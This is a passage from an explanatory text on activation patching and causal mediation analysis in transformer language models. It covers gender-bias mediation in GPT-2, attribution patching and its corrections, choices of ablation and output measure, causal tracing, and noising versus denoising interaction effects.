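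To study neurons, they put 169 professions into 17 templates, such as "The nurse cried because", making 2,873 prompts. They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman", and patched neurons at that word's position. For attention heads they used Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences that test whether gender stereotypes affect whom a system takes a pronoun to refer to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes "she" the nurse, and "was screaming" makes her the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights, not its output.

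The experiments covered GPT-2 in five sizes, from a distilled version with 82 million parameters to GPT-2 XL with 1.56 billion, plus a GPT-2 Small with random weights as a control. The table gives the average total effects. The last column is the sum of the indirect effects of patching each neuron separately on the profession prompts.

| Model | Winobias | Winogender | Professions | Professions, neurons summed |
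|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | |
| Distilled | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| Large | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

On the profession prompts, the control clearly shows that the bias comes from training. The evidence is weaker for the other two collections, where the effects are small and the random network's effects are not far below those of the smallest trained networks. In their main results, Vig and colleagues left out every sentence with a negative total effect, along with the bottom quarter of those with a positive effect. For GPT-2 Small on Winobias, this kept 87 of 160 sentences and raised the average effect from 0.115 to 0.249. This selection would produce a positive average even if the effects across all sentences averaged zero, so the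 findings about heads apply only to sentences on which the model showed the bias.

Most of the effect through attention came from a few heads in the middle layers. Vig and colleagues built up a set of heads one at a time, always adding the one that increased the joint indirect effect the most. In GPT-2 Small, 10 heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. One of the strongest heads attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate (the nurse, if the pronoun is "she"), and another attended to the anti-stereotypical one. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, but this procedure reaches the total before it gets to them. About 4 per cent of neurons were enough, and more than half of these were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it.

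Vig and colleagues then compared patching all heads together with patching each head separately and adding up the results. The two figures differed by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent, depending on the model. They conclude that the heads work mostly independently, and the numbers support this for these prompts.

In GPT-2 Small, the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons reinforce one another, but much of the gap could come from how the effects are measured. Suppose 100 neurons each multiply the pronoun ratio by 1.05, whatever the others do. Each then has an effect of 0.05, and these effects add up to 5. Patching all 100 together multiplies the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131.5, an effect of about 130. If the effects were measured in logits, they would add up exactly. The comparison therefore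 doesn't establish that the neurons reinforce one another, and repeating it with logit differences would be a better test.

Finally, Vig and colleagues observed that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads roughly add up to the total, which they found surprising in such a nonlinear model. For the sum to be exact, a head must have the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the network is reading:

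Y(x') − Y(x', M(x)) = Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x).

They computed both sides for every head and every Winobias sentence and fitted a straight line. The slope was 1.04 and the intercept 0.00, very close to the 1 and 0 that perfect agreement would give. But R² was 0.78, so the line left about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and the effects add up better on average than for individual heads and sentences. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the agreement to the prompts, which differ by only one pronoun.

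### Estimating all the effects from one gradient

Patching every head in GPT-2 Small takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts, which is manageable. It becomes less manageable with larger models or smaller components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per position. Patching each of them would take 2.7 billion runs for every such pair of prompts.

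Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate:

effect of patching M ≈ (M(x') − M(x)) · ∂Y/∂M.

The derivative ∂Y/∂M is the rate at which the output changes when M changes very slightly from its value on the original prompt. If M is a vector, the derivative is too, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations, and backpropagation computes the derivatives for all components in one backward pass. Three passes therefore give an estimate for every component.

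In the toy network, the estimates match the patched runs exactly. The derivative of Y with respect to A is 3, with 2 from the direct path and 1 from the path through C. Patching changes A by −2, so the estimated effect on Y is −6. For C, the derivative is 1 and the estimate is −2. For B, the estimate is 0.

The method extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at one point, so it fails when the true relationship is curved. For attention weights, the curve is sharp. A key is the vector at an earlier word that determines how strongly a head attends to that word. When only one key changes, the attention weight on its word follows the sigmoid function σ(k) = 1/(1 + e^(−k)), where k is the word's score relative to the others. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends.

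Suppose k is 8 on the original prompt and −2 on the alternative, and Y = 5σ(k). The head puts nearly all its attention on the word in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. Patching lowers Y from 5.00 to 0.60, a change of −4.40. But the slope of Y at k = 8 is 0.0017. Multiplying this by the change in k, −10, gives an estimate of −0.017, which is more than 250 times too small. A researcher ranking components by their estimates would probably overlook this one.

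Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives in Pythia-12B, especially among keys and queries (a query is the vector at the word a head is attending from, which the head compares with the keys). Their improved method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weight exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the weight changes by −0.88 and Y changes by 5 for each unit of weight, so AtP* correctly estimates the effect as −4.40. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less extra compute than two forward passes.

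*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead uses integrated gradients, a technique originally developed to find which words of an input matter. It averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. At k = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average slope of Y is 0.375, which gives an estimate of −3.75.

| Method | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | −4.40 |
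| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| Attention weight recalculated, then gradient | −4.40 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −3.75 |

Integrated gradients works better in the example than it would in a real network. In the example, only the component under study can change, but Hanna and colleagues feed the network blends of the two prompts' embeddings, so every component changes at each step.

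They tested the method on the 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 Small. Over six tasks, its estimates correlated above 0.8 with the results of actual patching, always more strongly than those of plain attribution patching. However, its errors were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the connections better only near the top. This improvement still mattered in practice. In a subject-verb agreement task, the circuits built from plain estimates did not reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they contained 1,000 connections. The behaviour depends on the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the plain estimates scored too low and integrated gradients scored high.

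Averaging also removes a problem with one popular output measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the unpatched model's. The divergence is zero without patching and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that the plain method can't work with this measure, because it would estimate every component's effect as zero.

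### When two routes nearly cancel

Even without a flat region, the gradient can miss a component whose effects on the output have opposite signs. In a medical example that Pearl takes from Hesslow, a birth control pill may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. In a network, a neuron can raise the logit difference directly through the residual stream and lower it through later layers that use the neuron's output.

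Suppose a component's direct effect is +5 and its effect through a later layer is −4.5. Patching then measures a total effect of +0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, making it −4.95, the estimated total is +0.05, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues deal with this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. When they block the layer that carries the −4.5, the +5 shows up. They then average the absolute values of the estimates. This is the second part of AtP*. In Pythia-12B it greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. Two of these had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if the routes nearly cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its low estimate must have another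 explanation, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. The correction matters less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because such near-cancellations tend to be specific to one pair.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by their attribution patching estimates, then patching only the top ones to measure their actual effects. This exposes any top component whose estimate was too high, but leaves components with low estimates untested. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the ranking could have missed.

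On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this procedure found the most important components with less compute than any alternative tested. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated text. The tests measured how well the method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates effect sizes. The researchers are also less sure about whole layers, because patching a layer makes a larger change, and a linear approximation is more likely to be inaccurate for larger changes.

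Later work shows that the accuracy of these estimates can vary widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and actual effects in two models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter not significantly different from zero. Accurate estimates in one model are therefore little reason to skip checking the estimates in another.

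*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) used further training to remove layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small, then repeated the comparison on the residual stream, where attribution patching does especially badly. The estimates were about as inaccurate as before, although many researchers had suspected that this rescaling step, which Nanda called "a particularly thorny nonlinearity", caused the errors.

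Two papers from 2026 propose corrections. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes. In its simplest form, this method doubles the number of backward passes. The extra term helps where the relationship curves gently, but in a flat region both the slope and the curvature are close to zero, so the correction is small. In the sigmoid example, a second-order term computed at k = 8 moves the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10.

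*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) relies on the errors being concentrated in a few components. In its GPT-2 experiment, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error on test prompts, and components with large errors on one set of prompts also had large errors on another. A few real patches can therefore show which estimates need correcting, and by roughly how much.

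## Choosing what replaces a component's activity

To test a component, a researcher has to replace its activation with another value. The effects in the previous section rely on values from a second prompt, usually a matched one, but researchers also use zeros, averages, values from unrelated prompts and random noise. For the same component on the same prompt, these choices can give very different results.

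A network with one component shows how different. As before, let S be +1 for "The manager" and −1 for "The managers", and let Y be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". This time the component M has a large constant part, which the next layer subtracts again:

M = 5 + S

Y = 3M − 15

Y is therefore +3 for the singular and −3 for the plural. The table gives the results on "The manager", where M is normally 6.

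| Replacement | Value of M | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +3 | |
| Zero | 0 | −15 | −18 |
| Mean over both prompts | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Value from a random prompt | 6 or 4 | +3 or −3 | 0 or −6 |
| Own value plus noise (standard deviation 1) | about 6 | about +3 | 0 on average, standard deviation 3 |
| Value from the matched prompt | 4 | −3 | −6 |

Zero ablation shows what happens when a component's whole output disappears. Here, 15 of the 18 points come from losing the 5, which is constant across prompts and has nothing to do with singular or plural. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, similarly splits a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, so the paper takes a large effect as evidence only that the model does worse when the head is removed completely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*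 (2026) points out that there is usually no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Mueller makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an added tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features.

Mean ablation keeps a component's average activity over a dataset and removes whatever distinguishes the current prompt from that average. How much it removes depends on the dataset. A mean over sentences about managers keeps everything those sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next, while a mean over general text would lose most of that.

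Resample ablation replaces the component's activity with its value on a randomly chosen prompt. The component really takes this value on that prompt, but the value carries information about the wrong prompt. If that prompt has the same answer as the original, nothing changes, so researchers average over many draws.

Noise disturbs a component's activity without deleting it, and the size of the effect depends on how much noise the researcher adds. Substituting activity from a matched prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts.

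In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call a method a total ablation if the replacement value is independent of the prompt. Zeros, means and random draws meet this condition. Adding noise does not, because the replacement still includes the original value. Activations from matched prompts don't either, since those prompts share most of their words with the original and their activations may still contain information that helps with the task.

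### When the choice changes the finding

In the toy network, zero and mean ablation differ because of the constant 5. If that constant were 0, they would agree. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern in real models. It ablated the 1 per cent of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon, once with zeros and once with means, and compared the drops in accuracy. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, the two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 or above, and mean activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where mean activations often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Mean ablation also separated the chosen units poorly from random ones, with accuracy falling by 7.88 per cent on average for the chosen units and 5.82 per cent for the random ones.

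Different replacements give similar results often enough that a single check can be reassuring. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five heads that mattered most to Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems. Performance on these problems fell by 40.6 per cent when zeros replaced the heads' activity and by 36.3 per cent when means did. Arithmetic performance fell by 60.2 and 55.4 per cent respectively, while a general measure of performance fell by only 1 per cent in both cases.

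But some findings depend entirely on the replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from different bands of inputs and tested whether each worked best on its own band. The circuits showed a small advantage with resampled values, which was statistically significant in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model with means, and it vanished with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

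Zero ablation can also make the wrong components look important. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, kept one set of heads in Llama-3B and zeroed the rest. On several languages, accuracy was highest when the heads kept were ones that the paper's method had scored near zero. Yet zeroing those heads in the full model did much less damage than zeroing the heads of the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that other heads could do the same work, or that zeroing the rest had removed interference.

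For these reasons, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) treats the replacement rule as part of what a researcher claims about a circuit. A claim that a circuit reproduces some behaviour is incomplete unless the researcher specifies what, if anything, replaced the activity outside the circuit.

### A matched prompt makes the question contrastive

A matched prompt lets a researcher ask why the model gave one answer *rather than another*, and the choice of prompt determines the other answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which a model completes with "Germany". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one component responds to "is the leader of" by raising the logits of all countries by 4, and another raises the logit of the named person's country by 3. The table shows how much the logit of "Germany"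 changes when each component takes its value from one of two other prompts.

| Patched component | From "Joe Biden is the leader of" | From "The recipe needs two cups of" |
|---|---|---|
| Raises all countries | 0 | −4 |
| Raises the named person's country | −3 | −3 |

If only the name changes, the first component has the same value on both prompts, so patching it does nothing. The experiment identifies only the other component and explains why the model wrote "Germany" rather than "America". If the whole sentence changes, the experiment identifies both components and explains why the model wrote "Germany" rather than, say, "flour". Both results are correct, but the first result doesn't show that the model needs only one component to produce "Germany".

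Heimersheim and Nanda give three ways to vary the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre traces where the model processes the landmark and recalls its location. Translating the prompt into Italian traces how the model represents the language, while the model may recall the fact in the same way. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces what determines which attribute the model recalls. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) similarly uses two alternative prompts for multiple-choice questions, one that changes the correct option's symbol and one that changes its content, to study choosing an answer separately from linking it to a symbol.

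However, Li and Janson point out that somebody has to design new pairs for each task, and that there may be no suitable pair for general behaviours. Writing a coherent paragraph, for instance, has no obvious matched prompt. Zeros, means and random draws, by contrast, work for any task.

### Causal tracing

Adding noise seemed to solve this problem, because it produces an altered prompt automatically. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They called the method causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", it works as follows:

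1. Run the model normally and save all its internal states.
2. Run it again, adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one state to its saved value. A state here is the residual stream at one token after one layer. Record how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

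Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that the model could complete correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent, and they report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt recovered much of the lost probability, as expected, because the model computes its answer there. The new finding was that restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token also recovered much of it. Restoring a single state at that token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the loss.

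They then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single output generally had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. In a further test, they restored a state while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those in higher layers mostly kept it, as one would expect if the low-layer states have their effect through the MLPs in between.

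From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the subject's last token. There were exceptions, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric, for which the decisive token was "Mitsubishi". They also edited facts by changing the weights of one MLP layer, but successful editing is weaker evidence than it seems for where the model recalls a fact.

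The amount of noise mattered. With a third as much, the probability of the right answer hardly fell, which left too little to restore.

### Noise compared with swapped prompts

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how far these results depend on noise. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts and either added noise to the subject or replaced it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring layers had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects, this peak was not prominent, whichever output measure they used. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

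Some of the peak's height came from restoring several layers together. With noise and windows of five layers, the peak was 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The window figures therefore measure the joint effect of a group of layers and provide little information about any one layer in it.

Noise and swapping can give different results without noise being misleading, because the two methods measure different things. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous European landmark. Noise can remove that information as well, so restoring the original state has more lost information to recover. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory, and they found sharper peaks with swapping in some arithmetic tasks on another model, GPT-J.

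Zhang and Nanda's evidence against using noise comes mainly from indirect object identification. In this task, GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and co-workers had already identified a circuit of attention heads for the task. At the end of the sentence, the circuit's "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and raise that name's logit. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, largely determine where the name movers attend. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer.

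In the normal runs, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After the swap, the pattern was the same with the two names exchanged. With noise, the heads divided their attention almost equally, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda see this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads. But one would also expect an even split if the model had no information about which name came twice.

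In their next, more convincing test, they restored the S-inhibition heads to their normal values, which should direct the name movers back to "Mary". This restored 104 per cent of the logit difference after a swap but only 49 per cent after noise, and after noise the name movers' attention did not return to normal. Noise also made head 10 in layer 0 (0.10) appear to harm performance, although Wang and co-workers had found that the head helps.

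Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever suitable pairs exist and using noise otherwise. The results also depend on which words are swapped. Swapping the second "John" missed most of the three name movers, but changing the first "John" and "Mary" to random names usually revealed all of them.

### Optimal ablation

According to Li and Janson, total ablation can hurt a model's performance in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. The replacement can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then respond as if to a different prompt, or later layers may receive contradictory information of a kind that never occurred in training.

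Two small examples show these effects separately. In the first, M is +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, and the later layers compute Y = M². Y is always 4, so the sign of M doesn't affect Y. In the second, P and Q are either both +2 or both −2, and Y = P × Q, which is again always 4. The table shows the average squared error in Y after ablating M or P.

| Replacement | M in Y = M² | P in Y = P × Q |
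|---|---|---|
| Mean (0) | 16 | 16 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0 | 32 |
| Best constant | 0 | 16 |

In the first example, replacing M with its mean does damage even though M carries no useful information, because M is never actually 0. In the second, a random draw gives P the wrong sign half the time, and in those cases the error is twice as large as with the best constant.

Optimal ablation uses this best constant. Let N(x) be the network's output on prompt x, N(x, a) its output when the ablated component has the constant value a, and L a measure of the difference between two outputs. The constant is

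a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(N(X, a), N(X))],

where E is the average over prompts X from the task. Li and Janson find it with gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, starting from the mean.

No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacing the component with the optimal constant. Every total ablation replaces the component with a fixed or random value that doesn't depend on the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss under another total ablation comes from spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other ablation does.

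They measured this extra loss for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that with random draws and 33.0 per cent of that with means. If one accepts their definition, most of the harm measured with the older methods came from the replacement value. The ranking of components under optimal ablation was also the closest to the ranking under matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for means and random draws and 0.59 for zeros.

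Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing with an optimised constant in place of the subject's embeddings, and the effects became more concentrated. For windows of five attention layers at the last token, the highest recovery rose from 20.2 per cent of the lost probability with noise to 42.6 per cent with the constant. The average recovery in the middle layers, around 15 to 23, fell from 7.0 to 1.7 per cent.

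Circuits also look better under optimal ablation. On the same name task, with 1,000 connections left intact, the best circuit had a loss 32 per cent lower than the best circuit under matched-prompt ablation and 62 per cent lower than the best under mean ablation. Some of this improvement may come from the constants themselves, because the search adjusts them while it chooses the connections.

One objection is that the optimised constant a* may be a value that the component never takes on real prompts. In the second example, the best constant is 0, although P is always +2 or −2. For a vector with hundreds of entries, gradient descent could find a constant much further from anything the network normally produces. A low loss shows only that the output stayed close to the original, so the internal states may still be very different.

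The same objection applies to the mean, so it is no reason to prefer the mean. But it does limit what a researcher can conclude from optimal ablation, which measures how well the network could do without information from the component when the most helpful constant replaces its activity. Measuring how much the difference between Merkel and Biden matters to the answer still requires a matched prompt.

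### How to measure the output

The choice of output measure can change the ranking of components even when the interventions are the same. Suppose the logits at the end of the sentence about John and Mary are 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 2 for "the", and that these are the only possible tokens. "Mary" then has a probability of 66.5 per cent. The table shows the effect of removing the contributions of three components, one at a time.

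| Contribution removed | Probability of "Mary" (percentage points) | Logit of "Mary" minus "John" | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 to both names | −40.6 | 0 | 0.45 |
| +1 to "Mary" | −24.3 | −1 | 0.12 |
| −1.5 to "John" | −15.9 | −1.5 | 0.14 |

Ranking the components by probability gives the order shown, and ranking them by logit difference reverses it. The divergence, which covers all three tokens, gives a third order. The logit difference is the right choice for explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", because it leaves out the component that raises both names. But that component matters for explaining why the model writes a name at all.

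The change in probability also depends heavily on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A component that makes the same contribution to the residual stream on two prompts can therefore look unimportant on one and decisive on the other. Accuracy is even coarser because it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely.

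In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the choice of measure changed where factual recall seemed to happen. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total under logit difference.

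Zhang and Nanda also missed a component that works against the right answer when they measured effects by probability. Head 11.10 of GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of the correct name. After the swap, the probability of that name was already down to 3 per cent, so restoring the head could lower it by 3 points at most. It fell by 2.2 points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of 2.7 points. They did detect the head when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

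Some tasks require comparing more than two tokens. After "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", any two-digit number above 12 would make sense. For tasks like this, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the acceptable endings and subtracts those of all the others. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options and compares the change in the correct option's logit with the average change across all four.

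Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it can reward plain damage. Researchers often convert it into a recovery score:

(patched − alternative) / (original − alternative).

Each term is the logit difference in that run, so a score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, calculates this score from logits because they give a more stable score than probabilities. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the original prompt and −3 on the alternative. A patch that scrambles the model until every token has the same logit brings the difference to 0, and the score is (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5. The patch appears to restore half of the behaviour, although the right answer is now no more likely than any other token. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits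 separately, to see whether the right answer's logit has risen or only the wrong answer's has fallen.

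## Interaction between a component and the rest of the network

Even with the replacement value and output measure fixed, a component's effect on a pair of prompts can depend on whether the rest of the network is processing the original prompt or the alternative. The interaction effect measures this dependence as the difference between the two effects. For one attention head in GPT-2 Small, the larger effect is almost nine times the smaller.

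### Necessity and sufficiency

For a component M, the effects of noising (patching from the alternative prompt x' into a run on the original prompt x) and denoising (the reverse) are:

- Noising effect: Y(x) − Y(x, M(x'))
- Denoising effect: Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x')

With these signs, both numbers are positive for a component that supports the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the two runs to test different claims. If noising M breaks the behaviour, M's original value was necessary to maintain it. If denoising M brings the behaviour back, that value was sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other, as three very small networks show. Each has two parts, U and V, which both equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. The table gives the effects of patching U, which are the same as those of patching V.

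| Output | Both parts at 1 | One at 1, one at 0 | Both at 0 | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = U + V | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = U × V | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Y = max(U, V) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the sum, U adds 1 whatever the value of V. In the product, U is necessary, but restoring it alone leaves the output at 0 because V is still 0. In the maximum, U is sufficient but not necessary, since V can keep the output at 1 without it. A researcher who only used noising would conclude that neither component of the maximum matters.

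Heimersheim and Nanda call the product an AND gate and the maximum an OR gate. They describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. With random words as the alternative prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary, while denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron.

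The neuron passes the denoising test because its saved value already includes the contributions of the head and both embeddings. It is "sufficient" only in the sense that this value is enough to restore the answer; the neuron could not have computed the value without the head. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit, whereas noising finds parts that belong to it. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both tests, because a set of components that can change the output may not be the only such set.

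Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn the contrast into a way of sorting the connections in a circuit. They search for a circuit twice, once with each kind of patching:

- Connections that only the noising search finds belong to AND gates.
- Connections that only the denoising search finds belong to OR gates.
- Connections that both searches find simply add up.

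This approach requires about two searches instead of one, which is far less computation than testing combinations of components. A circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still leave out part of the mechanism, because one branch of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the output and a search that rewards small circuits will drop the others. In the experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths with different functions that were all needed.

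The sorting assumes that both searches are equally strict. If one has a lower threshold for keeping a connection, it will keep some purely additive connections that the other drops, and those connections will look like AND or OR gates. Real components often fall between the types. For example, in a network with Y = U + V + UV, U has a noising effect of 2 and a denoising effect of 1, so part of its effect is independent of V and part depends on V.

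### The interaction effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues build their analysis on the difference in the table's last column:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction effect,

where the interaction effect is

Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x', M(x)) + Y(x').

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every component and every pair of prompts. A positive interaction means the component contributes more when the rest of the network is in its original state, and a negative one means it contributes less.

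Besides the "natural" (noising) and "pure" (denoising) indirect effects, they define a "pure direct effect", Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x'), which is what the rest of the network achieves while M keeps its alternative value. The total difference between the prompts, Y(x) − Y(x'), is then the sum of three terms:

| Output | Pure indirect | Pure direct | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = U + V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
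| Y = U × V | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Y = max(U, V) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For the product, the whole effect is interaction, so there is no correct way to divide it between U and V. In the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues, the direct and indirect effects of attention heads roughly added up to the total effect, so the interactions were small on average.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because denoising keeps every route around the component at its alternative value, so only the component's own route carries the change. The word can mislead, because the alternative prompt is also a context and the effect might be different in another one. If the two prompts swap roles, the noising and denoising effects swap too, apart from their signs, so neither effect is independent of context.

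### Why any component can interact

In a transformer, every component adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries information around that component to later layers. Let h be the component's output and r everything else in the stream at that point. Later layers receive only the sum r + h. If Ψ is the function that turns this sum into the output measure, and h' and r' are the values on the alternative prompt, the interaction effect is

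Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h') − Ψ(r' + h) + Ψ(r' + h').

Suppose Ψ is affine, so that Ψ(z) = c + w·z, where c is a constant and w contains a fixed weight for each entry of the stream. Then c appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, and each of w·r, w·r', w·h and w·h' appears once with each sign, so everything cancels and the interaction is zero. Ψ needs to be affine only over the region between the four runs.

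Attention, MLPs and layer normalisation are all nonlinear, so Ψ is usually curved. A single neuron can produce either an AND gate or an OR gate. Let r and h each be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, and take a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. If its input is r + h − 1, it outputs 1 only when both r and h are 1, which matches their product. If its input is 1 − r − h and a later layer subtracts its output from 1, the result is 1 when at least one of r and h is 1, which matches their maximum.

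For a smooth Ψ, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction equals

(h − h')ᵀ H̄ (r − r'),

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. With Ψ(z) = z² and the same values of r and h, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the interaction is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The four runs give the same answer: 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2.

The formula also explains why similar prompts produce small interactions. If changing the prompt barely changes either the component or the rest of the stream, one of the two differences is close to zero. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use prompts that differ only slightly for exploratory work, because denoising otherwise tends to find too little and noising too much.

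Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found very small interactions in transformers built with Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into network weights. Several interpretability benchmarks use such models, so a method may do well on them without being tested on the interactions in a trained network. They attribute the small interactions to the models being piecewise affine, meaning that they consist of flat pieces joined at kinks. This property alone isn't a sufficient explanation. The neuron above is also piecewise affine, but it interacts because the four runs fall on both sides of its kink.

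### The indirect-object circuit

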